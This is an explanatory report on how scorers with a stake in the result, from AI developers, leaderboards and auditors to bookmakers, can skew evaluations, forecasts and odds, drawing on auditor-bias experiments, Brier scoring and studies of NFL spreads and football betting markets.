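# When the party scoring AI evaluations and forecasts has a stake in the result

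## Who scores, who pays and who gains

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. Few people who buy or regulate a model run these tests themselves. They rely on other people's results, such as a percentage score on a set of problems, a place in a ranking or an auditor's opinion of a company's safety claims. Whoever produces a result often stands to gain or lose money or reputation from it. The same is true of many who publish odds and forecasts, and of some who decide which forecasts came true.

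Consider one model, built to write software, and four ways of scoring it.

In one case, the company that built a model runs a benchmark on it and announces the result on launch day. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked by a fixed method, so that different models' scores can be compared. This one might have 500 programming problems, of which the model solves 410, for a score of 82%. In another case, the company enters the model on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes, and the leaderboard's operator also sells testing services to the company.

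In the third arrangement, the company hires an auditor. An audit covers more than a benchmark does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In the fourth, the company pays a fee into a common pool, and a body outside its control chooses an evaluator by lot and pays it from the pool.

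The model is the same throughout. If every scorer were equally able and equally candid, its score would be much the same too.

It helps to distinguish four roles: the party being scored; the scorer, who produces the score, price, audit opinion or ruling that others rely on; the payer; and the reader, who relies on the score to make a decision.

| Arrangement | Party scored | Scorer | Payer | Who picks the scorer |
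|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker tests its own model | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Leaderboard that sells to the maker | Company | Leaderboard operator | Company, through the services it buys | Company, by choosing where to enter |
| Hired auditor | Company | Auditor | Company | Company |
| Evaluator drawn by lot | Company | Evaluator | Company, through the pooled fee | Chance |

The company pays in every row, so knowing who paid for a test does not distinguish the hired auditor from the evaluator drawn by lot, although most people would trust them differently. The difference is that the company can choose the hired auditor and drop it next year.

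The table leaves out the people who read the scores, because they neither pay for the scoring nor choose the scorer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists these readers as consumers, regulators, investors and other funders, and the press. Consumers use scores to judge abilities they cannot assess directly, regulators cannot observe those abilities either, and investment tends to go to high scorers. More officials will soon be among the readers, because Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

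The term "third-party evaluation" can obscure who pays the evaluator. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, ranks evaluations by independence, from first-party (in-house) to second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). But the term "third party" is also used more broadly for any outside body, whoever pays it. In that sense, the leaderboard, the hired auditor and the evaluator drawn by lot all carry out third-party evaluation, and readers can infer from the term only that the company did not do the evaluation itself.

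### Five points of discretion

A scorer that wanted a higher number for the software-writing model would seldom need to make one up. Someone has to make at least five choices, each of which can change the result while every published figure stays true.

1. Choosing the question or the test. A model that learned mostly from modern programming languages will look better on 500 problems in those languages than on 500 repairs to old banking code. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate two kinds of say over a test. One party decides what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to analyse the results; another may only supply tasks within those rules. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its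 main testing.

2. Setting the conditions. These include the time allowed, the tools the model may use and the number of tries. Tries alone can make an enormous difference. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and the scorer gives credit for any success in five independent tries, the score is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%.

3. Deciding who may take part or check. Outside testers need access to the model, and often to records that only its developer holds. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators could see and demanding very short turnaround times. A bookmaker makes a choice of the same kind when it decides how much a winning customer may bet.

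4. Deciding what to publish. A company that has run twelve benchmarks can announce seven. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether somebody softened or withheld the bad findings.

5. Settling the outcome. Settlement is the decision on what happened, which determines who won a bet or how a forecast scores. It sounds mechanical and frequently isn't. Suppose the question was whether an AI model would win a gold medal at a mathematics contest by July, and a model reached the gold-medal mark with more time than the human contestants had. Somebody has to rule on that. Benchmarks pose the same problem in miniature, whenever a program passes the automatic checks but ignores half of the instructions.

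The scorer does not always make these choices. Kalkar and colleagues find that the companies developing the most advanced models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information. An auditor with nothing to gain can therefore produce a flattering report if the company chose the test and can veto publication.

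Adan and colleagues set a demanding standard for calling an evaluation independent. The evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and access. They must also be able to run the tests and keep repeating them over time.

### A stake in the result and a stake in being used

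A stake is anything the scorer gains or loses depending on the score. The company in the first arrangement has one, since a score of 82% brings in more sales than 74%.

The evaluator drawn by lot gets the same fee whichever number it reports, but it earns nothing unless somebody keeps commissioning evaluations. A betting exchange is in a similar position. It matches customers who take opposite sides of a bet, takes no side itself and collects a commission whoever wins, so it wants many bets but has no reason to want a particular winner. An interest in being used gives the scorer no reason to push one model's number up or down, though it may well do other damage, for instance by leading the scorer to favour tests that are expensive, frequent or likely to make headlines.

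A scorer has a stake in the result when the party being scored decides whether to use it again. Kalkar and colleagues describe how AI companies can shop around among evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. This is a contingent payment (payment or future business that depends on the result), even if the contract specifies a flat fee.

A scorer can have a stake in the result even when no money changes hands. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, note that researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure face an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. A university group that charges nothing can therefore have a stake, and a fairly large one if its whole research programme depends on one developer's models.

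### Deliberate distortion and unintended bias

A scorer with a stake in the result can go wrong in two ways. It may shade its report, meaning that it forms an honest estimate but reports something else because it gains by doing so. Or the stake may bias the estimate itself, so that the scorer reports what it believes but still errs in the direction that benefits it.

The second fault may be more common among professionals. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by giving 139 working auditors five invented cases that the accounting rules did not clearly decide. Half of the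 auditors read that the firm had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those told they worked for the firm approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor. The gap is modest, but it appeared even though the auditors had no real client and no fee depended on their answers.

A second experiment by Moore and colleagues tested belief more directly. Members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, each with an agent who advised on its value. The agents then gave the experimenter a private valuation, with a bonus if it came close to that of a neutral expert panel. Favouring the client at that stage could only hurt an agent's chance of the bonus. The panel valued the company at $14 million, but sellers' agents still put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents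 thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts.

Agents received a flat fee, a share of their client's gains or the chance of future business, and their private valuations did not differ significantly by payment method. This does not prove that contingent payment is harmless, because the study had 56 agents spread over six groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clearer finding is that a flat fee combined with a reward for accuracy did not remove the bias.

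The two faults need different remedies. Fines and bonuses can discourage shading, because a scorer that shades knows the true figure and can report it instead. They do little about an engineer who sincerely thinks that the settings giving 82% show what the model can really do.

### Odds, spreads and the Brier score

To tell whether a scorer has shaded a score, an outsider needs to know what the scorer believed or, failing that, what was true. Outsiders seldom know either for AI scores. In betting, they do learn what was true, because matches have known results, and researchers can compare thousands of published prices with thousands of those results. This report therefore uses betting as evidence about scorers with a stake, which requires a few betting terms.

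A bookmaker is a firm that offers odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets. Decimal odds give the total that a winning bet returns for each unit staked. At odds of 4, a winning $10 bet returns $40, including the original $10. The implied probability is one divided by the odds, so odds of 4 imply 25%, the chance at which the customer would break even in the long run. The implied probabilities for all possible outcomes usually add up to more than 100%. Odds of 1.91 on each side of an even contest imply 52.4% each, or 104.7% in total, and the excess reflects the bookmaker's commission. Commission alone does not distort the relative chances, but a bookmaker can also shade the odds, which means moving the odds on one side away from its own best estimate because customers will accept worse odds on that side.

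In sports with high scores, bookmakers often quote a point spread instead, a handicap on the favourite. If the spread is 6.5 points, a bet on the favourite pays out only if the favourite wins by 7 or more. With equal odds on both sides, the spread is an estimate of the margin that the favourite is as likely to exceed as to fall short of.

Forecasters who state probabilities outright need a different kind of marking. The standard method comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", that is, predicting whatever would score well in place of what they expected. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score in its common modern form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.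 Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles both figures and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

The merit of squaring shows when the forecaster considers lying. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is $p$ and reports $r$. The score to expect is

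$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. If the forecaster's belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one.

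All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony consults a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and the forecaster believes it is 40%. Reporting just over 50% worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score only from 0.24 to about 0.25, so a very small kickback would make up for the loss.

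Squaring the error gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but it also means that small departures from honesty barely worsen that score. Reporting a probability one percentage point away from what the forecaster believes worsens the expected score by 0.0001, and reporting one ten points away worsens it by 0.01. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and has an outside gain that rises steadily with the reported probability, at a rate of $b$ units of score. The forecaster then does best by reporting $p + b/2$, up to a maximum of 100%. Even a small $b$ therefore rewards some overstatement, unless $p$ is already 100%.

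## How bookmakers profit by setting skewed prices

According to the usual explanation of how bookmakers make money, they have no stake in who wins. A bookmaker moves its price until customers have bet equal amounts on both sides, pays the winners with the losers' money and keeps its commission. It has to predict how customers will bet, but it needs no opinion about the match. In *The Balanced Book Myth*, the economist Karl Whelan found versions of this account in Google's AI summary, on Reddit and Wikipedia, and in a leading finance journal.

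Another economist, Steven Levitt, made the best-known challenge to it in *How Do Markets Function?* (2002). Levitt started from the odd fact that bookmakers announce a price and then barely change it, whereas share prices move constantly as buyers and sellers arrive. In America's National Football League (NFL), the point spread posted on Tuesday was within one point of the spread at Sunday's kick-off in 90% of games.

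Levitt saw three ways for a business to survive like that. It might know its customers so well that its opening price balances the money bet on each side. It might be better than its customers at predicting games, so it can post the fair price, accept lopsided betting and still earn its commission on average. Or it might be good at predicting both games and customers. It can then earn even more by posting a price it knows is slightly wrong, so that the side customers like to back wins a little less often than it would at the fair price. Levitt argued that bookmakers do this, which makes them a clear case of a scorer that shades.

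### Expected profit on a bet

On the usual American terms, a customer who bets against the spread risks \$110 to win \$100. Let $v$ be the commission as a fraction of the amount a bet can win, so here $v = 0.1$. Let $f$ be the share of the money on the favourite, also measured by the amount the bets can win, and let $p$ be the chance that the favourite beats the spread.

The bookmaker wins the money on the favourite when the favourite falls short, and the money on the underdog when the favourite succeeds. On average it wins this share of all the bets:

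$$(1-p)f + p(1-f) = f + p - 2pf.$$

It collects $1+v$ on every unit it wins and pays out 1 on every unit it loses. Its expected profit per unit bet is therefore

$$(1+v)(f+p-2pf) - \big[1-(f+p-2pf)\big] = (2+v)(f+p-2pf) - 1.$$

If $p$ is one half, the term $f+p-2pf$ equals one half for any $f$, and the profit is $v/2$. The same is true for any $p$ if $f$ is one half. So a bookmaker can earn its 5 cents per dollar either by getting the price right or by balancing the money bet on the two sides.

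Rearranging the formula shows where a bookmaker could earn more than that:

$$\frac{v}{2} - 2(2+v)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(f-\tfrac12\right).$$

The second term adds to profit when $p$ and $f$ lie on opposite sides of one half, that is, when most of the money is on a team that usually fails to beat the spread. A bookmaker can lower $p$ by raising the spread, for example by requiring the favourite to win by 8 points when a fair handicap would be 7.

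Customers notice worse terms, though, and some of them switch sides. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that 60% of the money goes on the favourite at a fair price, and that this share drops by 2.5 percentage points for each point the bookmaker takes off the favourite's chance:

$$f = 0.6 + 2.5(p - 0.5).$$

With $v = 0.1$, the results are as follows.

| Favourite's chance of beating the spread | Share of money on the favourite | Expected profit per \$100 bet |
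|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair price) | 60% | \$5.00 |
| 49% | 57.5% | \$5.32 |
| 48% | 55% | \$5.42 |
| 47% | 52.5% | \$5.32 |
| 46% (balanced book) | 50% | \$5.00 |

The most profitable price is 48%, exactly halfway between the fair price and the price that balances the book. The best price is at the midpoint whenever customers' response to the price is linear, because the extra profit is then a parabola that is zero at both ends. If their response is curved, the best price still lies between the two ends but need not be at the midpoint.

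A bookmaker that balanced its book against a biased public would therefore have to skew its price more than one trying to maximize profit. In the invented case, it would have to move its price to 46%, and it would earn nothing extra from the skew.

Setting the balanced price would also expose the bookmaker to losses. A customer who risks \$110 to win \$100 breaks even by winning 110 bets out of 210, or 52.4%. At the balanced price, underdogs beat the spread 54% of the time, so anybody who backed every underdog would make money in the long run. Levitt expected the amounts available for such a bet to be enormous, since winners' funds grow and easy profits attract newcomers. The bookmaker can therefore shade the price only until the unpopular side's chance of winning nears 52.4% and the popular side's nears 47.6%. Beyond that, customers can profit by backing the unpopular side. With a more biased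 public (say, 70% of the money on the favourite at a fair price), the formula alone would put the favourite's chance at 46%, and the bookmaker would have to stop short of that.

### The contest data

Researchers had many past prices and results but few records of how much customers had bet on each side. Levitt instead used data from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 NFL season. The 285 entrants each paid \$250 and were supposed to pick five games a week against the spread for 17 weeks, though only 100 made picks every week. The entrant with the most correct picks won 60% of the \$71,250 pool. In total, entrants made 19,770 picks on 242 games.

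The picks were very uneven. In the median game, almost two-thirds of them were on one side. The more popular team drew between 50% and 55% of the picks in only a fifth of the games, but would have done so in nearly two-thirds of them if entrants had chosen by coin toss.

The lopsided picks were easy to foresee, which suggests that the bookmaker had not simply misjudged its customers. Entrants preferred favourites, especially those playing away from home. In over 90% of the games with a visiting favourite, that team drew more picks than the home side. A bookmaker that wanted balanced picks could have checked the fixture list and raised the spread for those games.

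Levitt then checked whether the popular kinds of team also did worse against the spread, as deliberate shading would require. The table sets the contest alongside 21 earlier and current seasons of results, almost 5,000 games. (Levitt gives the long-run figures for favourites, and those for underdogs are the remainder.)

| Type of team | Share of picks in its games | Picks that won, 2001–02 | Games won against the spread, 1980–2001 |
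|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting favourite | 68.2% | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| Home favourite | 56.1% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% | 53.3% |

In both columns, more popular types of team beat the spread less often. Favourites as a whole beat it in 48.2% of games over the 21 seasons, just inside the 47.6% limit. Home underdogs are the exception, beating the spread in 53.3% of games, often enough to give their backers a small profit. But there were only 1,483 such games, so the margin of error is more than a percentage point either way, and the true rate could easily be at or below the ceiling.

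Weighting the long-run win rates by the entrants' choices gives customers an expected win rate of 49.45%, against 50% at fair prices. This small difference matters because the bookmaker's gross profit is only 5% at fair prices and rises by 2.1 percentage points for every point that its customers' win rate falls. Levitt calculated that skewed prices raise gross profit to 6.16%, an increase of 23%. They add little risk, because gains and losses on separate games largely cancel out. Levitt put the chance of a losing season at under one in a hundred.

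The 23% is only an expected figure. The entrants actually won 50.1% of their picks, so on ordinary bets of equal size the bookmaker would have made about 4.8%, slightly less than with a balanced book. One possible reason for the shortfall is that, within each type of team, the picks many entrants agreed on may have been better than the rest. Levitt found only weak evidence of this, which was not statistically significant. Luck over a couple of hundred games would explain the shortfall just as well.

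The strategy also depends on the bookmaker knowing more than its customers. Levitt looked for skilled entrants and found none, since those who picked well earlier in the season were no more likely to pick well later. If many entrants had been skilled, a bookmaker taking large positions would have lost money.

Contest picks are an imperfect proxy for bets. Every pick counted the same, so the data cannot show whether people would have staked more on some games than others. Entrants had paid in advance, so each additional pick cost them nothing. Most of the prize money went to the winner, so entrants had some reason to choose teams that others would avoid, which would make the picks look more balanced than real betting. The most important limitation is that the data cover only one season at one bookmaker.

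### Tests on real betting

Better data soon appeared when Sportsbook.com, a large online bookmaker, began to publish the percentage of dollars that customers had bet on each side of every game. In *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, Paul and Weinbach collected these figures for all 256 regular-season games of 2006–07. Bettors put more money on the same kinds of teams that Levitt's entrants had preferred. From the pattern across games, Paul and Weinbach estimated that a home team favoured by 3 points would draw about 56% of the dollars and a visiting team favoured by 7 about 77%. They doubted that bettors care much for visiting teams as such, and thought that the public likes good teams, which are favourites even when they travel.

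The bookmaker also made money when the betting was lopsided. In the 103 games where at least 70% of the dollars were on the favourite, the underdog beat the spread 66 times, or 64%. A customer who used the bookmaker's website to find those underdogs and bet \$110 on each would have made \$2,530. That is far above what Levitt's ceiling permits and more than a sensible bookmaker would give away on purpose, so much of it was presumably luck. Customers also preferred to bet that the two teams' combined score would be high, but the bookmaker made much less by taking the other side of those bets. When more than 55% of the money was on a high score, low scores won barely half the time.

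Studies of other seasons and sports mostly found the same pattern. *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (Paul and Weinbach, 2008) found that favourites in professional basketball drew a disproportionate share of bets at four bookmakers over three seasons, and that their share grew with the spread. *Revisiting the Balanced Book Hypothesis* (Paul and Weinbach, 2021) studied the 2020 NFL season and again rejected the hypothesis that bookmakers set prices to balance the bets on each side. Bettors still preferred visiting favourites and big favourites, and bets on underdogs won more often than they would have at fair prices. For bets on combined scores, the results split evenly.

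It is less clear whether the imbalance adds much to profit. *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits* (Humphreys, 2010) used the average betting shares at four online bookmakers for the NFL seasons from 2005 to 2008. On the usual terms, a bookmaker is sure to profit only if the favourite draws between 47.6% and 52.4% of the money. The share of bets was outside that range in nine games out of ten, so the bookmakers nearly always stood to lose money on one of the two results.

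Humphreys then simulated bookmakers' returns, assuming equal betting on every game and bets of the same average size on both teams. At closing spreads, the bookmakers would have made 3.7%, 7.7%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the four seasons, compared with 5% every season from a balanced book. The average is just under 5.5%, which would make the gain about a tenth of gross profit rather than Levitt's 23%. Even this smaller gain is uncertain, because the results of single games varied so much in the simulation that the four-season average has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the apparent gain.

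Krieger, Fodor and Stevenson (2013) criticized the 23% figure most directly, in *The Sensitivity of Findings of Expected Bookmaker Profitability*. They repeated the exercise using a similar contest covering 2004 to 2010 and found a "dramatically smaller" increase in expected profit.

The edge on home underdogs did not last either. Paul and Weinbach note that anyone who started betting on them in the 2005–06 season would have lost heavily. Scott Tainsky and Yoon Tae Sung analysed the 2002 to 2009 seasons and concluded that simple rules, such as always backing the underdog, might work for a season but were unlikely to pay in the long run (University of Illinois, *A better bet?*). Krieger and Shank (2026), in *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, calculated that a customer betting \$110 against the spread on every NFL favourite would lose \$4.50 a game on average, and one backing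 every underdog would lose \$3.11. Favourites were still the worse bet, but neither rule made money, which is roughly what Levitt's theory predicts for a bookmaker that stays under the ceiling.

Shading on this scale is hard to detect. In the seasons Humphreys studied, final margins scattered around the spread with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so moving the spread by about two-thirds of a point is enough to lower the favourite's chance from 50% to 48%. One season of 256 games gives the spread's average error only to within about 0.8 points, which is too imprecise to reveal a skew that small. Humphreys ran the standard test of whether closing spreads predict margins without bias, and they passed in three seasons out of four, but passing does not show that a price is unbiased to within half a point. Levitt needed 21 seasons of data to show that favourites fell short of 50%.

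### Seized records and personal prices

All of these studies infer bookmakers' intentions from totals. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) instead uses bookmakers' own records, which prosecutors released after seizing them from illegal operations in and around New York between 1995 and 2000. The records cover six bookmakers. The largest took nearly \$200 million in bets a year and often won or lost \$100,000 in a day on half a million dollars of bets.

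A bookmaker that dislikes such swings can offset its position by betting with another bookmaker. The largest operation never did this, and it did little to balance its book through prices. When it stood to lose \$25,000 if a team won, it raised the probability implied by its odds for further bets on that team by about 0.4 percentage points.

In the same records, bookmakers' prices followed the legal market in Las Vegas almost exactly, since customers with access to both could exploit any gap. The exceptions were prices for local teams and loyal fans. One small bookmaker moved its spreads about a point against New York teams. The largest set each customer's prices using their betting history. About a quarter of its customers were what Strumpf calls Yankees loyalists, who backed the New York baseball team in at least 90% of their bets on its games. Strumpf estimates they were willing to pay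 an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet, almost twice the normal commission on baseball.

Personal prices of this kind work only when the bookmaker is confident which side the customer will take and the customer has nowhere else to bet. The bookmaker needs that confidence because worse terms on one team mean better terms on the other. Few of the bets met both conditions. Strumpf calculated that the practice added about 0.3 percentage points to net revenue per bet, on top of a commission of 2% to 3%. The sample is unusual because it consists of bookmakers who got caught, although Strumpf found their methods similar to those in other accounts of the trade.

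Bookmakers themselves reject the balanced-book story. Whelan quotes Jay Kornegay, who long ran a large Las Vegas sportsbook, calling it "a little urban legend". Whelan also notes that DraftKings, the second-largest American sportsbook, now publishes how its customers' money is split, and very few of its markets are close to even.

Whelan is nonetheless wary of the further claim that bookmakers profit by shading against the public, on the grounds that DraftKings would never publish those percentages if they could help anyone beat it. This is a good reason to doubt betting systems that promise easy money from opposing the crowd, but a weaker reason to doubt shading itself. A skew that leaves the unpopular side winning 51% of the time raises the bookmaker's profit without helping customers, who need to win 52.4% of their bets to break even. Sportsbook.com also did publish its percentages in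 a season when they would have helped customers beat it.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for some parts of Levitt's account than for others. In every dataset with betting volumes, bookmakers routinely take large positions on one side of a bet. Over long periods, prices are skewed slightly against NFL favourites. The extra profit is uncertain and could be anywhere from very little to perhaps a quarter of the gross margin.

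### Why longshots get the worst odds

Shading is much harder to see in point-spread betting, where the spread puts both sides near 50%, than in bets on who will win outright. Economists have long known that bets on unlikely winners lose more per dollar than bets on favourites, a pattern they call favourite-longshot bias. Common explanations are that gamblers enjoy risk or overestimate small chances.

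Hegarty, who worked for many years as a bookmaker, and Whelan offer an explanation that needs neither in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (2026). They assume that bettors are right on average but disagree with one another. Suppose that, ignoring draws, Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley, and Burnley have a 20% chance of winning. Fair decimal odds, which match these chances, are 1.25 on City and 5 on Burnley. Suppose also that each team's keenest supporters overestimate its chance by ten percentage points.

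| | City | Burnley |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 80% | 20% |
| Fair odds | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Keenest supporter's estimate | 90% | 30% |
| Worst odds that supporter will accept | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Cut from the fair odds | one-ninth | one-third |

The two supporters are equally wrong in percentage points, but the Burnley supporter will accept odds a third below the fair ones, while the City supporter will accept odds only a ninth below. (Whelan summarizes Burnley's odds as 50% worse. The implied probability does rise by 50%, from 20% to 30%, but the payout falls by a third.) A bookmaker with no serious competition can therefore charge Burnley's backers far more before they stop betting.

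It will not go all the way to 3.33, since at those odds only the single keenest supporter would bet. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, work out where a monopolist stops. Let bettors' estimates be spread evenly between $p - \sigma$ and $p + \sigma$, where $p$ is the true chance. Each person bets if their estimate is at least the implied probability $q$, so the number of bets is proportional to $p + \sigma - q$. The bookmaker pays out $1/q$ with probability $p$, and if running costs are zero it expects to keep $1 - p/q$ of each dollar. Multiplying the two and choosing the best $q$ gives

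$$q = \sqrt{p(p+\sigma)}.$$

The probability implied by the monopolist's odds is the geometric mean of the true chance and the most optimistic estimate. As in Levitt's linear case, the most profitable price is partway between the fair price and the price at which the extra profit falls to zero. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the odds are 1.18 on City, 6% below fair, and 4.08 on Burnley, 18% below fair.

These odds would mislead a reader trying to work out each team's chances. The implied probabilities are 84.9% and 24.5%, which add up to 109.3%. The usual way to remove the commission is to divide each by the total, which gives 77.6% and 22.4%. If the bookmaker had taken the same commission from both sides, this method would have recovered 80% and 20%. Here it overstates the weaker team's chances because it counts part of the higher commission on that team as probability.

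Competition should remove the effect. If one bookmaker offers 4.08 on a bet worth 5, a rival can offer 4.5, take the customers and still profit. Rivals keep undercutting each other until every bet carries the same thin margin, no matter how keen people are to back it. Football allows a comparison because people bet on the same matches in two different markets.

Retail bookmakers with high margins dominate the ordinary market, where customers bet on a home win, an away win or a draw. Professional gamblers favour the other market, Asian handicap betting, which deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling the bet. With a handicap of 1.5, for example, a bet on the stronger team wins only if that team wins by at least two goals. Bookmakers in this market compete for professional gamblers on price and make their money from a high volume of bets.

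The 2023 version covers 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues over 11 seasons. Bets with about a 26% chance of winning and bets with about a 48% chance lost the following shares of the money staked:

| Market | About 26% chance | About 48% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Home win, away win or draw | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Asian handicap | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The less likely bets lost 50% more than the more likely ones in the retail market, but slightly less in the handicap market. The 2026 version extends the comparison to about 150,000 matches and again shows a strong bias in the retail market and none in the handicap market.

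Draws offer a sharper test. In an even match, bettors who favour the home team and bettors who favour the away team disagree about each team's chance of winning, but they roughly agree on the chance of a draw. If disagreement lets bookmakers charge more, draws in even matches should be fairly good value, even though a draw is a risky bet with about a one-in-three chance. When one team is a strong favourite, bettors mainly disagree about whether the other can hold on for a draw, so draws should become worse value than bets on the underdog. The football data show both patterns, which a simple taste for risk would not produce.

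The comparison is not an experiment, because nobody made a market more competitive to see what changed. The two kinds of bet also attract different customers, so some of the gap could come from who is betting. Handicaps leave few extreme longshots, so the comparison covers only the middle of the range. But *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* (Whelan) finds the same difference between the two markets even when the same bookmakers price the same matches, which supports market structure as the cause. Since these bookmakers skew prices in one market and not the other, they evidently do so knowingly.

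Levitt's skew in NFL spreads and this one in football odds have a similar logic. In both cases the bookmaker gives the worst value to the customers least likely to leave over it. NFL spreads favour underdogs because those customers like to back good teams, while football odds penalise underdogs because those customers believe in poor ones.

### Limits on winning customers

Every argument so far assumes that someone is free to bet against a bad price. That freedom sets Levitt's ceiling at 52.4%, and it kept the prices of Strumpf's bookmakers close to those in Las Vegas. A bookmaker that can turn such bettors away can skew its prices further.

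Many bookmakers turn away customers who win consistently. Hegarty and Whelan describe two types of online bookmaker. "Soft" bookmakers, which include the traditional European retail firms, spend heavily on marketing and keep their margins high. They limit how much consistently successful customers can bet and may eventually close their accounts. They may also ban someone for only ever taking the best odds available, even if that person doesn't win. Comparison websites can therefore give the wrong impression that these firms compete on price, because customers who seek out the best offer usually find that they can bet very little at it.

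The practice is older than mobile betting. Paul and Weinbach call it "booking to face", which means watching what each customer does and changing the rules for that customer. They used it to explain why the NFL skew had persisted even after a journal had described it. A bookmaker may refuse any bet, and it mainly limits people it suspects of being well informed. Paul and Weinbach expected the biases to shrink if the law made bookmakers accept all bets of any size. They also thought the skew persisted partly because bettors have limited money, since even a sound strategy can lose for a whole season and leave a bettor with nothing. Regulators in Britain and Massachusetts have since collected data on account limits.

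Bookmakers have a reason to limit skilled customers, because a wrong price can lose them money indefinitely, whereas the odds in roulette protect the casino whatever the players know. Levitt observed that even a few customers with an edge could be disastrous, because they could build up large funds or sell what they know to others. On this view, a bookmaker that limits these customers is like an insurer that declines a risk the applicant understands better than it does, and the limits let it offer everyone else entertainment at a stable price.

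Skewing prices is a choice of business model, and "sharp" bookmakers survive without it. They accept bets from professionals and treat those bets as information, adjusting their odds when well-informed customers bet heavily on one side. They earn low margins on high volumes. Hegarty and Whelan report that Pinnacle, one of the best known, sells its estimated probabilities to retail bookmakers. A retail firm can therefore buy a good estimate of the true chances, post less generous odds and refuse the customers most likely to spot the difference.

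Refusing informed customers harms people who rely on the odds as well as the customers themselves. An informed bet against a skewed price pushes it back towards the truth, or at least makes the skew expensive to maintain. When the bookmaker limits that customer to a few dollars, the price stays where it was, and people who see it can't tell that someone tried to correct it.

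## Betting exchanges that match customers and take no side

A bookmaker that limits a skilled customer is protecting its own money. A betting exchange loses nothing directly when a customer wins every week, because other customers pay the winnings.

Betting exchanges were still new when Levitt asked why bookmakers' prices behave so differently from share prices. Betfair, a British company, had opened one in June 2000, and it now handles about 90% of all exchange betting. Its records can be used to check fairly directly whether odds become more accurate when the operator has no stake in the result.

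### One bet on Italy

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) explains how a betting exchange works using a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025. On Betfair's website, customers could back Italy, which means betting that it would win, at decimal odds of 4.3. They could also lay Italy, which means betting that it would not win, at 4.4. Other customers offered both prices.

Suppose that Jim wants to bet £1 on Italy.

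1. Alice has already posted an offer to bet against Italy at odds of 4.3.
2. Jim accepts the offer, and Betfair matches the two of them.
3. Betfair takes £1 from Jim and £3.30 from Alice, the most that each can lose, and holds the combined £4.30.
4. If Italy wins, Jim receives the £4.30, a profit of £3.30. If Italy draws or loses, Alice receives it, a profit of £1.
5. Betfair keeps a commission on the winner's profit, typically 2% in recent years.

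Economists call Alice the maker of the bet, because she posted the offer, and Jim the taker, because he accepted it. Jim could also have been a maker by asking for 4.4 and waiting, at the risk that nobody would accept before kick-off.

Makers as a group benefit from the gap between 4.3 and 4.4, and takers pay for it. Betfair doesn't collect it. If Tom lays Italy at 4.4, Betfair matches him with Mary, who had asked for those odds. Tom puts up £3.40, Mary puts up £1, and one of them gets the £4.40.

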